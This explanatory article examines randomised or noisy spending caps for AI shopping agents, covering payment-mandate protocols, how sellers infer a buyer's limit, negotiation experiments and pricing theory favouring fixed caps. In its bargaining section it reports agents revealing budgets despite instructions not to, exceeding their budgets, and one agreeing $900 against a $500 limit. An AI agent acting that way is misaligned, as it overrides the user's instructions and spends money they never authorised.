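# Randomised or noisy spending caps for AI agents and the cost to user control

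## Spending caps for AI agents and why a user might disguise one

A spending cap is the most that a user allows an AI agent to pay on their behalf. The agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that searches shops, compares products and completes the purchase. The cap protects the user if the agent makes mistakes or overspends. But a seller who learns that a customer's agent may pay up to $200 has little reason to ask for less. One proposed defence is to disguise the cap. Before each purchase, software lowers it by a random amount or adds random error to it, so that nobody who sees the cap can tell the user's real limit from it. This randomness can stop purchases that the user wanted and leave the user unsure what the agent is allowed to do.

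### Handing a purchase to an agent

In the most cautious form of delegation, the agent shops and the user approves the payment. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on November 13, 2026 for a limited group of US subscribers, works this way. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, then confirms with, for example, a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits in advance, but left them out of the first rollout. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is little more than a faster checkout button, and expects the requirement to disappear.

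At an event covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026), an executive at the payment company Visa gave the example of a customer who asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150 and leaves the chatbot to find and buy a pair.

When a user is not present to approve a purchase, the agent has to rely on an earlier instruction, and somebody has to be able to check the purchase against it. A mandate serves this purpose by providing a signed, machine-readable record of what the user has authorised an agent to buy and pay. Google announced a standard for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The examples in *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* include a user who wants a pair of shoes as soon as the price drops below $100, and another who wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. The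 agent first repeats back what it has understood, and the user confirms and signs an "open" mandate, which holds the conditions. When the agent finds something that fits, it signs a "closed" mandate for that one transaction, and the parties handling the sale check the closed mandate against the open one.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* has separate fields for two spending limits. The "amount range" caps each payment at the maximum the user signed. The "budget" limits the total across all payments when the agent may use the same mandate repeatedly. A user who sets a cap of $200 and no budget, and allows ten purchases, puts $2,000 at risk. Adding a budget of $1,000 halves that amount, but a budget of $1,000 with no cap would let the agent spend it all on the first purchase. Disguise schemes concern the cap because it affects what a seller can charge for a single item.

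### What a seller does with the number

Suppose a user sends an agent to buy headphones and is willing to let it pay at most $200, the user's true limit. The headphones cost the seller $120 to supply. Any price between $120 and $200 leaves both sides better off than no sale, and the price determines how they split the $80 difference. The user's share, called the buyer surplus, is the true limit minus the price paid, or zero if the agent buys nothing. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, scores its buyers by the same formula. At a price of $160, the user and the seller gain $40 each. A seller who knows that the cap is $200 charges $200 and makes an $80 profit, leaving the user no surplus.

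In that last case, the user gets the headphones at a price they agreed to in advance, and nobody has broken a rule. But the user loses the discount they would have had from a seller who had to guess their limit. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) calls a customer's maximum willingness to pay the seller's central unknown, and shows that an agent's conversation with a seller can reveal it even when nobody states a number.

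Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, pointed out that a purchasing program needs a good deal of information about its owner's preferences to be useful, including the most the owner would pay, and that a seller who learns this figure can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer that extracts the whole surplus. Human shoppers mostly keep the figure in their heads, but a program has to store it and may have to show it to other programs to prove that it has authority to pay.

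The simplest agents make this problem worse, because a seller can find their cap without reading it. If an agent accepts any price at or below $200, a seller can open at $260 and come down $5 at a time. The agent refuses twelve offers and accepts the thirteenth, at $200. If the cap were $203, the seller would still sell at $200, only $3 below the cap. Two programs may complete the whole exchange in seconds at almost no cost.

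Varian described the reverse case, in which a selling agent takes any offer above its minimum and so sells for barely more than that minimum. The paper's real example is the Australian government's 1993 auction of satellite-television licences, in which a licence passed to the next-highest bid whenever the winner defaulted. A company called Ucom had placed several of the top bids on one licence. It defaulted on them in turn and eventually paid A$117 million for the licence, which it had first won at A$212 million.

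An agent can do better by treating the cap as a ceiling and bargaining below it. In a transcript from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer agent had $56 to spend on an item that cost the seller $23.24. The seller refused $25 and asked for $35. An agent that accepts anything under its cap would have paid the $35. This one said it could go no higher than $30, and the seller agreed, which left a surplus of $26. This is a single transcript, chosen to illustrate what the training achieved, but it does show that bargaining skill depends on the seller not seeing the cap. The agent was bluffing about its $30 limit, and the bluff would have achieved very little if the seller had known about the $56.

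Varian preferred another solution, changing the rules of the sale so that buyers lose nothing by being honest. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so buyers can state their true limits without raising the price and have no need to hide them. In an ordinary online shop, where one seller names a price and the buyer takes it or leaves it, keeping the limit secret matters.

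How much hiding the cap helps the user depends on the seller. A strategic seller sets its price according to what it knows or guesses about the buyer's cap, as in the $200 headphones example. A posted-price seller charges every buyer the same price regardless of their cap, so hiding the cap gains the user nothing.

### One number, two jobs

Users set spending caps to limit their losses. Banks and retailers worry, the Los Angeles Times reported, about customers who overspend, agents that buy the wrong item and payments that customers later disown. Visa lists spending limits among its guardrails, alongside approval steps and approved merchants. A confused or manipulated agent with a $200 cap can waste at most $200 on one purchase, but an agent can still buy badly within its cap. Wagman imagines an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday that books nonrefundable flights on the wrong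 weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, with every payment properly authorised. To limit losses, a cap should be a firm amount that the user knows and that whoever enforces it can check payments against.

A user who writes a $200 cap into an instruction also unintentionally signals their willingness to pay to anyone who can read it. The signal may be inaccurate. Someone who expects to pay $130 might set the cap at $200 to leave room for delivery and tax, and someone who would happily pay $250 in person might set it at $200 because they distrust the agent. In either case, a seller who sees the cap knows that a $200 payment will go through, and can charge that much if the agent accepts any price it is permitted to pay.

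Disguising a spending cap helps only with what the cap accidentally reveals to sellers, and it does so by changing the number that limits the agent's spending. A cap is harder for a seller to interpret if it moves, differs from what the user typed, and can't be traced back to the original figure, but these same properties make it a worse limit for the user. How much worse depends on whether the number moves up or down.

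### Two ways to disguise the limit

The first family of schemes uses a random cut. For each purchase, the software draws an amount at random, subtracts it from the true limit and enforces the result, which is the effective cap. Suppose the true limit is $200 and the cut is equally likely to be any amount up to $40, so the effective cap falls between $160 and $200. If the draw is $23, the effective cap is $177. A seller who reads that cap and charges $177 leaves the user a surplus of $23, where an undisguised cap would have left none. Across many such purchases the user would keep $20 on average, but a fixed cap of $180 would do the same, so the randomness needs some other justification. The true limit still works as a safety ceiling, because no draw lets the agent pay more than $200.

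The second family, calibrated noise, uses random error whose size is set by a formula from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting how much an output can reveal about the data behind it. In its usual form, the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. A draw of −$12 lowers the $200 limit to $188, but a draw of +$12 raises it to $212, which would let the agent spend more than the user's limit, and preventing that is the cap's first purpose.

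An agent working under an effective cap of $212 may pay $12 more than the $200 the user authorised. At $212 the buyer surplus is minus $12, which is worse than not buying the headphones, so *TERMS-Bench* forbids its buyers to accept such a deal. Under AP2, a payment of $212 would fail the check against a signed maximum of $200. Software could avoid this by writing $212 into the mandate before signing, but the mandate would then record consent to a figure the user never chose. The overspend would also be legally awkward, because *The Next AI Frontier*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats a price limit ("up to $400 each", for concert tickets) as part of an agent's express authority, and a dispute over a purchase starts with whether the agent stayed within that authority. Courts have yet to apply these principles to autonomous AI systems.

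Replacing any result above the true limit with the limit itself can reveal that limit to a seller who sees several caps. If the noise is symmetric around a true limit of $200, half of all draws land above $200, so the cap would be exactly $200 in half of all purchases. The seller could then identify the limit by noticing that the highest cap keeps recurring.

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, found the same problem in a similar scheme, which adds noise to an agent's successive offers rather than to the cap. When a noisy offer would exceed the buyer's budget, the software lowers it to the budget, and Rani acknowledges that this clipping can itself reveal the budget. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, the noise still reduced three prediction models' accuracy at guessing the budget from 82–83% to 33–40%.

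It is much less clear that the buyers in this simulation saved any money. Rani divides the agreed price by the buyer's budget and reports the rise from 0.890 to 0.908 as a slight improvement, but a buyer with a $200 limit would pay about $182 instead of $178. The test also could not have shown the benefit that matters most here, because the simulated eavesdropper never used what it learned to set a price.

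Randomised caps are still a proposal. AP2's list of payment constraints does not include any, although the protocol lets developers define new constraints. The arguments for and against randomised caps therefore come from pricing theory, privacy theory and experiments on related problems.

### What the disguise costs the user

The most visible drawback is that a purchase within the user's true limit can fail because the effective cap is lower than the price. If a seller offers the headphones at a fixed price of $180, an agent with a plain $200 cap buys them and leaves the user $20 better off. With a random cut of up to $40, the effective cap falls below $180 half the time, and the sale fails. The user loses an average of $10 per attempt in exchange for protection from a seller who was never going to exploit the cap. In Rani's simulations, noise on the offers lowered the share of negotiations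 that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4%.

Unpredictability is a separate problem, even when the averages look acceptable. Given the same instruction, the same agent may buy the $180 headphones on Monday and turn them down on Tuesday. A user who needs them for a flight on Wednesday cannot know beforehand whether the agent will buy them, and delegation is much less useful if the user has to come back and check.

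Random cuts can also confuse users. A user who set a $200 cap and sees a $180 purchase refused cannot tell whether the cause was a random cut, a declined card, a fraud check or a broken agent, unless somebody explains it. Many users would probably respond by raising the cap. If cuts can be as large as $40, entering $240 ensures that a $200 purchase always stays within the cap. But the agent may then pay as much as $240 when the cut is small and the seller asks for that much.

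## Find out who learns the cap and what that costs

Those drawbacks are worth accepting only if sellers can learn the cap and no measure with smaller drawbacks would stop them. A seller may be able to read the cap in the data sent with a payment, infer it from how the agent bargains, narrow it down from the prices the agent refuses, or estimate it from the customer's past payments.

### The number in the payment credential

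An agent makes a purchase by handing over a payment credential, usually a token that stands in for the user's card and restricts what the recipient can charge. Google released version 0.2 of AP2, which covers purchases made while the user is away, on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed a rival standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Its *Delegate payment* page lists the limits on a credential, and OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* explains how ChatGPT uses them. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a compatible product, the shared payment token.

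| Design | Field that holds the limit | Amount it normally contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Amount range and budget, in the open Payment Mandate | The cap that the user signed | Credential provider, card network, merchant's payment processor |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Maximum amount, in the allowance | The checkout total, in OpenAI's example | The merchant's payment provider, or a merchant that stores card details itself |
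| Stripe | Maximum amount, in the token's usage limits | The transaction total | The seller |

Of the three, only AP2 normally sends the user's real cap. Suppose a user has signed an open Payment Mandate with a maximum of $200, and the agent finds headphones for $160. The merchant signs a checkout that fixes the items and the price. The agent signs a closed mandate for $160 and sends both mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the user's payment details. The credential provider checks that the price is within the maximum, may pass the mandates to the card network, and issues a payment token. The agent gives the token to the merchant, whose payment processor checks that it belongs to this checkout.

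The merchant gets the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and is not a listed recipient of the Payment Mandate. But one company can fill several roles in AP2. The documentation's examples include one merchant that processes its own payments and another that acts as credential provider. A large marketplace with its own wallet could therefore read the $200 cap without breaking any rule. Developers could also leak the cap by adding a price condition to the open Checkout Mandate, because the merchant has to check every condition in it.

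The order of these steps limits the damage on a single purchase. The merchant commits to $160 before anyone on its side sees the $200 cap, so to charge more it would have to reject the payment and issue a new checkout. It can make more use of the cap in the next sale. A user can authorise repeat purchases under one AP2 mandate, for example monthly for up to a year, and a merchant who reads the cap in January can use it to set February's price. AP2 recommends giving mandates the shortest workable lifetime, and the one in its worked example expires after an hour. That stops anyone from reusing the mandate, but the merchant still knows the cap.

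Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* shows that the seller can see the token's maximum amount, its expiry time and how much the seller has charged so far. Showing the maximum does little harm if the agent sets it to the transaction total, as Stripe tells sellers it will, because the seller already knows that total. But the agent supplies the number, and a developer who wants to leave room for delivery charges might use the user's $200 cap instead, which the seller would then see. The Agentic Commerce Protocol defines its equivalent field only as the maximum charge, and OpenAI's version gives the checkout total only as an example value, so reviewers should check the amounts that the software actually sends.

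Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised, designed to work with AP2. Fourez (2026) announced it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, promising that the parties to a sale would share only the minimum necessary information, and only when needed. The announcement does not specify who may see a spending limit. "Minimum necessary" could include the cap for any company that has to check a price against it, so a reviewer would need to check Mastercard's published specification.

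### Hiding the number without noise

Verifiable Intent and AP2 both rely on selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a signed document reveal some fields and hide others. For each field that the holder may want to hide, software combines the value with a random string and computes a hash, a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. The signed document contains only the hashes. To reveal a field, the holder hands over the value and its random string, and the recipient recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. A price cap needs the random string because otherwise anyone could hash every whole-dollar amount up to $1,000 and see which one matched.

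Selective disclosure lets an agent prove that one shop is on an approved list without showing the rest. It works less well for a cap, because whoever checks that $160 is within the limit has to see the limit. AP2 lets the agent reveal entries in its lists of payees and payment cards separately, but does not do the same for the maximum amount. In its worked example, anyone who opens the list of constraints sees the $200 maximum. Agents must disclose only what a recipient needs, which protects the cap from companies that have no reason to check the amount. A cryptographic method called a range proof can show that a price is below a hidden limit, but AP2's document format does not provide one.

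An exact-amount token keeps the cap from the seller's side. Someone acting for the user compares the price with the cap, then issues a token good for that price and no more. A seller who inspects the token for the $160 headphones sees $160. However, the price has to be final. If delivery adds $6 afterwards, the payment fails and the agent needs a new token.

The cap also protects the user from the agent's own mistakes, so it matters who makes the comparison. If the agent checks the price and then sets the token's maximum, a confused or manipulated agent could authorise $900. OpenAI's specification addresses this by tying the token to a purchase the user has approved, but that doesn't help when the user is away.

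AP2 allows a safer arrangement, in which the credential provider reads the open mandate, enforces the $200 maximum and issues a token tied to the $160 purchase. The merchant's processor then has to check only that the token matches this checkout. For this check, AP2 suggests putting the closed mandate, which contains the $160 but not the $200, inside the token. However, AP2's sample flow for absent users has the processor verify "Payment Mandates" in the plural, so a team that copies the sample may send the processor the open mandate, which contains the cap.

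This arrangement keeps the cap exact and enforceable, and it hides the cap from the seller unless the seller is also the credential provider. It does not protect information the agent reveals before it pays.

### What the agent gives away while bargaining

An agent can reveal its cap by stating it, by making a first offer close to it, or by ceasing to bargain as soon as a price falls within it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested this by having nine language models negotiate with one another over 50 products from a set of electronics, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the list price. Buyers also knew their own budget, and sellers knew an estimated wholesale cost. The researchers ran each product at five budgets: 120% of the list price, the list price, halfway between list and wholesale, the wholesale cost, and 80% of the wholesale cost. They told buyers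 to get the lowest price possible and not to reveal the budget unless necessary.

Agents with more money bargained less. Average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points across the budget levels, and agents that could afford the list price tended to accept any offer within budget instead of pushing for a better one. Part of the gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can stay within it only by getting a discount. But that does not explain the early acceptances. Knowing that it had money to spare was enough to make an agent bargain less, even if the seller knew nothing.

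Stating the budget could push the price above the list price. In some conversations at the highest budget, the seller asked early how much the buyer could spend, the buyer answered despite its instructions, and they settled on a price above list and close to that figure. DeepSeek's two models and three of OpenAI's (GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) never paid more than the list price, while the other four models sometimes did. Of the experiments with negotiating agents described here, this one comes closest to showing what happens when a seller learns the cap. However, Zhu and colleagues found the pattern by reading a sample of conversations and did not compare sellers who knew the budget with sellers who didn't.

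Overpaying in this sense is different from breaking the cap. Agents exceeded their budgets only when the budget was below the list price, and overall violation rates ranged from 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that had $500 for an iPhone and agreed to pay $900. A firm limit at the payment stage would have helped that user, but keeping the cap secret would not have.

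Better training removes much of the leak. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the agent that bluffed to get a $30 price on a $56 budget had opened at $50 for the same item before training. When the seller asked for $60, it went straight to $56, treating its limit as a target. After training, it opened at $10. Across 128 products, the trained buyer kept 84% of the range between the seller's cost and its own budget on completed deals, compared with 24% before training and 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. Its budget violations fell from 10.4% to 0.1%.

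These results give a rough idea of what a leaked cap might cost. At the same shares of the $80 range in the headphones example, the untrained buyer would pay about $181, GPT-5.4 about $165 and the trained buyer about $133. If a seller knew the cap and each agent agreed to pay $200, the leak would cost their users about $19, $35 and $67. A user with a skilled agent therefore has more reason to hide the cap than a user whose agent already pays close to it.

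Some sellers can push an agent up to its cap without knowing what it is. The same researchers instructed a seller to refuse nearly every offer. In the deals that still went through, the agents raised their own offers almost to the cap, so GPT-5.4 kept only 1.6% of the range and the trained buyer kept 13%. Hiding the cap does not prevent this, but giving the agent a lower one might, whether it is random or fixed.

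Sellers can also be trained. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller to maximise its profit using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and learns from the ones that score well. The seller had one product, three buyers, and seven messages to divide among them. One buyer could pay 100–115% of the list price, another 65–80% and the third 40–55%, but the seller did not know which was which. All three buyers used a model that had already learned to bargain hard. The researchers made every buyer open at 25–30% of the list price so that first offers revealed as little as possible about the buyers' budgets.

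The trained seller made 99.5% of its deals with the richest buyer, compared with 35% to 57% for the 12 other models. On completed deals, it captured 70% of the difference between its cost and the list price, while no other model captured more than 19%. In one transcript, it was selling a stroller accessory that cost it $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. It quoted the list price to each buyer in turn and watched who raised their bid. One buyer went from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. That buyer's hidden limit was $38.37.

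In another test, Liu and colleagues let five buyers choose their own opening offers. The buyer with the largest budget made the highest opening offer 63.7% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Budgets influenced first offers even among agents trained to bargain hard.

This is good evidence that a seller can find out which buyer has the most to spend, but that is easier than working out a buyer's exact cap. In the main test, only one buyer could afford the list price, so a seller who kept asking for it would find that buyer without estimating a budget. The training also gave no extra reward for prices above the list price, so the seller had no reason to push a rich buyer further. It is still unknown how much a seller would gain by trying to find the cap itself.

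A broader benchmark suggests that buyers start at a disadvantage even when both sides keep their limits secret. In *AgenticPay*, Liu, Gu and Song (2026) tested five models on 111 negotiation tasks, with goods ranging from used phones to businesses. Every model scored higher as a seller than as a buyer. GPT-5.2 scored 81.1 as a seller and 58.5 as a buyer. Under the benchmark's formula, this means the seller took roughly 70% of the range between the two sides' limits. Buyers may have revealed more about their limits through their offers, or they may just have conceded sooner. The benchmark cannot separate these explanations because it has no tasks in which the seller knows the buyer's limit.

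In the only one of these experiments that used real goods, a buyer announced its spending limit but paid less than that. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings, with $100 each to spend. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent looking for a bicycle told the whole market it had up to $100. A seller with a folding bike in need of repair asked for $75, and the two agreed on $65. In a parallel run, a weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

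The bicycle is a single example from a friendly market, which Anthropic acknowledges it did not make especially competitive. Prices did differ systematically with the quality of the model. For the same item, buyers represented by the stronger model paid $2.45 less on average and sellers received $2.68 more, in a market where the average price was about $20. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on what it paid. Everyone had the same $100 limit, so the experiment could not show how a different limit would affect prices.

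Instructions therefore look like a weak defence. Several models in the 2025 experiment disclosed their budgets after being told not to, and aggressive instructions made no measurable difference in Anthropic's market. A more reliable option is to withhold the cap from the bargaining agent so that it can't disclose it. The credential provider can enforce the $200 maximum while the agent works from market prices or a separate target, such as $150. None of these experiments tested this option, since every buyer knew its own budget.

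None of these experiments included the most direct test, in which the same buyers and sellers negotiate over the same products and only the seller's knowledge of the cap varies. None tested randomised caps either. A team considering noise could do both with its own agent by showing sellers no cap, the true cap or a randomised cap, and comparing the prices and the number of completed sales. The results would be more useful than any estimate taken from these experiments.

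### What refusals reveal

An agent that doesn't disclose its cap still reveals information about it by accepting or refusing prices. The seller who came down from $260 in $5 steps found the cap this way. A refusal reveals less when the agent could have had other reasons for it. For example, an agent that compares shops may turn down $190 because a competitor charges $170, whatever its own cap is. If an agent buys anything within its cap, its refusals reveal much more, because only the cap makes it refuse.

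The merchant gets the clearest signal of the cap when the agent agrees to a price and the payment then fails. Under AP2, a credential provider that finds a payment above the maximum must send the agent a receipt with an error. Even without a copy, the merchant can tell that something went wrong because the token it is waiting for never arrives. If the agent returns a moment later and asks for a lower price, the merchant can guess that the first price was above the cap. This is a particular risk for an agent that doesn't know its own cap, because it may agree to a price that the credential provider will reject.

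Designers can weaken the signal by having the agent ask the credential provider whether a price is acceptable before it agrees to anything, give the merchant no reason for walking away, and try another shop before returning. The merchant would then see only an abandoned checkout, which could have many causes. Exact-amount tokens also help, but less. If a merchant tries to add $5 to the bill, the charge fails, and the merchant learns only that the token covers the agreed price.

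None of this hides the cap completely. As long as the cap decides whether some purchases go through, a seller who can vary the price and watch the result can learn about it. Randomising the cap makes each refusal weaker evidence, because the seller can't tell whether the user's limit is low or the cap was randomly set low for that purchase. A seller who can try repeatedly may still be able to work out the limit.

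### What past purchases reveal

A seller learns from each completed purchase that the customer was willing to pay at least the sale price. If a user's agent has bought three pairs of headphones for $120, $150 and $185, the seller knows that the limit on the last pair was at least $185 and may open at that price next time.

To use this history, the seller has to recognise the customer, and payment credentials make that easy. Stripe's sample token includes the cardholder's name, the card's last four digits and an identifying "fingerprint" for the card. The closed mandate in AP2's worked example also includes the last four digits. Exact-amount tokens don't prevent this, because the seller knows what it charged. A virtual card number that changes with each purchase would make payments harder to link, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol has a field for marking such cards. But a delivery address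 or shop account will often identify the customer anyway.

The credential provider and the card network may hold a more revealing record, because under AP2 they can see the caps as well as the prices. They also need some of that history to enforce limits such as a $1,000 budget across several purchases, since they have to add up what the agent has already spent. The protocol's disclosure rules govern what the agent shows to each company, so a user who doesn't want these records to reach merchants has to rely on contracts and privacy law.

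A random cut protects the user less here than it does with refusals. The effective cap is never higher than the true limit, so a seller who sees a purchase at $185 still learns that the true limit was at least $185. The cut only makes it harder for the seller to tell how much higher the limit is. Noise that can also raise the cap would make the lower bound uncertain too, but only by sometimes letting the agent spend more than the true limit.

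### Deciding whether noise has a job to do

Simpler fixes should come before noise. In most designs, the team can issue exact-amount tokens, leave enforcement to a credential provider independent of the seller, and give the bargaining agent a target price instead of the cap. If the user buys mostly from sellers with posted prices, these measures won't lower the price, and noise would only block purchases.

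Noise is worth considering when a strategic seller can still learn about the cap after these changes. One such seller is a marketplace that runs the user's wallet and must read the maximum to enforce it. Another is a seller who deals with the same customer often enough to test different prices and learn from the refusals. In the marketplace's case, the user could instead sign a lower maximum, which would hide the true limit without randomness.

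## Choose between a random cut and a fixed lower cap

A fixed lower cap is easier to build, explain and check than a random cut. It also usually leaves the user at least as well off if every seller sets its price in response to the cap. A random cut can do better when most sellers charge everyone the same price and only a few respond to the cap.

The dollar figures in this comparison are original calculations from a simple model, not market measurements. The agent buys whenever the price is at or below its effective cap. Each seller names one price and cannot try another. A strategic seller knows the true limit and how the software draws the random cut, but not the size of the cut for this purchase. Both the seller and the user are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain.

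In the model, this seller already knows the $200 limit, so any benefit comes from the agent's refusal to pay that much, not from secrecy.

The assumption that sellers will use what they know is reasonable. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra, who estimated that personalised prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% over the best uniform price and cut total consumer surplus by 23%. But more than 60% of consumers got a lower price. People willing to pay more than the typical customer have the most to gain from a lower cap.

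### How a strategic seller prices against a random cut

Call the true limit C, the seller's cost k and the largest possible cut s. If every cut between zero and s is equally likely, the effective cap is equally likely to fall anywhere between C − s and C. At a price p within that range, the agent buys with probability (C − p)/s. The seller's expected profit is its margin multiplied by that probability:

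(p − k) × (C − p)/s

The terms p − k and C − p always add up to C − k. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the seller's profit peaks at p = (C + k)/2, halfway between its cost and the user's limit. But the agent always accepts a price of C − s, so the seller has no reason to charge less. Its best price is therefore the higher of C − s and (C + k)/2.

If s is at most (C − k)/2, the seller charges C − s and always makes the sale, as it would with a fixed cap of C − s. If s is larger, the seller charges (C + k)/2 and loses some sales.

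For the headphones, C is $200 and k is $120, so the halfway price is $160 and the dividing line is a cut of up to $40. With a cut of up to $20, the effective cap is between $180 and $200. The seller charges $180, always sells, and earns $60, while the user keeps $20. If it charged $190, it would sell only half the time and earn an average of $35. A fixed cap of $180 produces the same price, sale and surplus.

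With a random cut of up to $60, the effective cap can be as low as $140. The seller could charge $140 and always make the sale, but would earn only $20. At $160, the seller makes the sale two times in three and earns an average of $26.67, so it charges $160. The user keeps $40 on each completed purchase, which averages $26.67 per attempt, and goes without headphones a third of the time. With a fixed cap of $160, the seller would have charged the same price and no purchases would have failed, so the user would have kept $40 every time.

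The user's average surplus therefore peaks at $40 when the maximum random cut is $40, and falls to $20 when the maximum is $80.

The random cut averages $20, but the seller lowers its price by the largest possible cut, $40, because a higher price would lose too many sales. The user therefore pays $160, even though the effective cap is usually well above that. The higher caps make no difference with this seller, but they would let the agent buy from an ordinary shop that charges $175.

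All of this depends on the seller committing to a price before it can see the random cut. Otherwise, the user's average surplus from a cut of up to $40 falls back to $20. AP2's order of steps ensures this commitment for a single purchase, unless a marketplace runs the user's wallet and has the effective cap before it quotes a price.

### When the user does not know the seller's cost

A user who knew that the headphones cost the seller $120 could set a fixed cap just above that and keep almost all of the $80. Users rarely know this. Suppose instead that only the seller knows its cost, which is equally likely to be anything from $100 to $200.

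With a fixed cap of $150, sellers whose cost is below $150 charge $150 and the rest don't sell. The agent completes half its purchases and saves $50 on each, so its average surplus is $25 per attempt. With a random cut of up to $50, each seller charges the price halfway between its own cost and $200. The agent again completes half its purchases, but its average surplus is $16.67 per attempt.

| Purchases completed | Fixed cap | Average surplus | Random cut | Average surplus |
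|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $150 | $25.00 | Up to $50 | $16.67 |
| 62.5% | $162.50 | $23.44 | Up to $37.50 | $18.75 |
| 80% | $180 | $16.00 | Up to $20 | $14.67 |

A uniform random cut yields at most $18.75 here (middle row), while the best fixed cap yields $25. The gap narrows as the cuts get smaller. A user who wants to complete 80% of purchases gives up only $1.33 per attempt by randomising.

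Compared with the fixed cap, the random cut loses the user an average of $32 on a seller with a cost of $140 and gains an average of $2 on a seller with a cost of $180. The first seller charges $150 against the fixed cap, and the user keeps $50. Against the random cut of up to $50, the same seller charges $170 and makes the sale 60% of the time, which leaves the user an average of $18. The second seller can't sell at all under the fixed cap. Under the random cut, it charges $190 and makes the sale 20% of the time, which leaves the user an average of $2.

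### Why one firm price usually wins

These results are special cases of a general theorem about bargaining. In *Optimal Selling Strategies*, Riley and Zeckhauser (1983) asked whether a seller who meets buyers one at a time should haggle or name a single take-it-or-leave-it price. They considered almost any form of haggling, including one in which the buyer makes an offer and the seller accepts it with a probability that depends on its size. A random cap reverses these roles, so that the seller names a price and the agent accepts it with some probability.

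They found that the single price is best. Haggling lets a seller charge eager buyers more, but it also encourages them to refuse a high price in the hope of a lower one, which always loses the seller more than the higher prices gain. A random cap similarly tempts a seller with a low cost to ask for more in the hope of a high cap, as the $140 seller did.

The proof starts from how likely each kind of buyer is to get the item. Buyers choose whatever suits them best, so under any scheme a buyer who values the item more must be at least as likely to get it as one who values it less. The seller's expected profit is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so the seller wants them as high as possible where the weights are positive and as low as possible where they are negative. Even if the weights change sign many times, the best pattern that never decreases has a single step, from no chance of a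 sale to a certain sale, which is what a firm price produces.

The same reasoning works for the user who doesn't know the seller's cost. Buying from a seller with cost c creates a gain of $200 − c for the two sides to share. But agreeing to buy from that seller also means that every cheaper seller can hold out for a slightly higher price. With costs spread evenly from $100 to $200, this second effect takes away c − $100. What remains for the user is:

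(200 − c) − (c − 100) = 300 − 2c

This weight is positive when c is below $150 and negative above it. The user should therefore always buy from sellers with costs below $150 and never from the others, which a fixed cap of $150 achieves. A random cut sometimes fails to buy from the cheaper sellers and sometimes buys from the more expensive ones. The weight also falls steadily as costs rise, so the best way to reach any target share of completed purchases is to buy from the cheapest sellers. A fixed cap does this, so it is also better than a random cut at 80%.

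Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) works through the same numbers from the seller's side. A seller has an item it doesn't value, and the only bidder's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller does best by refusing anything below 50, which brings in an average of 25. Subtracting each headphone seller's cost from $200 turns the headphone problem into this one. The paper derives optimal auctions for many bidders, but shows that with only one bidder the best auction is a single price, even for awkward distributions of valuations.

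*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) reports a result in the same direction from an experiment that randomised AI shoppers' reasoning budgets, meaning the amount of text a model may generate while working out a decision. It compared a buyer with a fixed budget with one that sometimes drew a larger budget at random. Sellers couldn't see the draw in advance, so they responded to the mix of possible budgets. On 12 matched scenarios, the estimated bound on consumer surplus was lower under the random policy than under a fixed budget of 1,024 tokens. This is weak support at most, because the sample is small and a reasoning budget is not a spending cap.

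### The conditions behind the theorem

The user must be able to commit to the cap, because if the agent refuses $160 and the user then raises the cap, sellers learn to hold out. Riley and Zeckhauser expected firm prices from large stores with reputations to protect, and haggling from a country antique shop that may never see the customer again. A signed mandate gives an ordinary shopper some of the large store's firmness, provided they don't sign a new one whenever a purchase fails. In Xie's model, the buying agent's limit is credible because neither side can easily override its agent once the agents have seen their private information.

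That model also uses a fixed lower cap. The user programs the agent to demand a minimum share of the product's estimated value. An agent that estimates a value of $200 and requires 10% for the user will pay at most $180. Such a cap can still block a purchase that both sides would consider fair. If the seller also promises to leave the buyer 10%, but estimates the value at $210, it charges $189 and the agent refuses.

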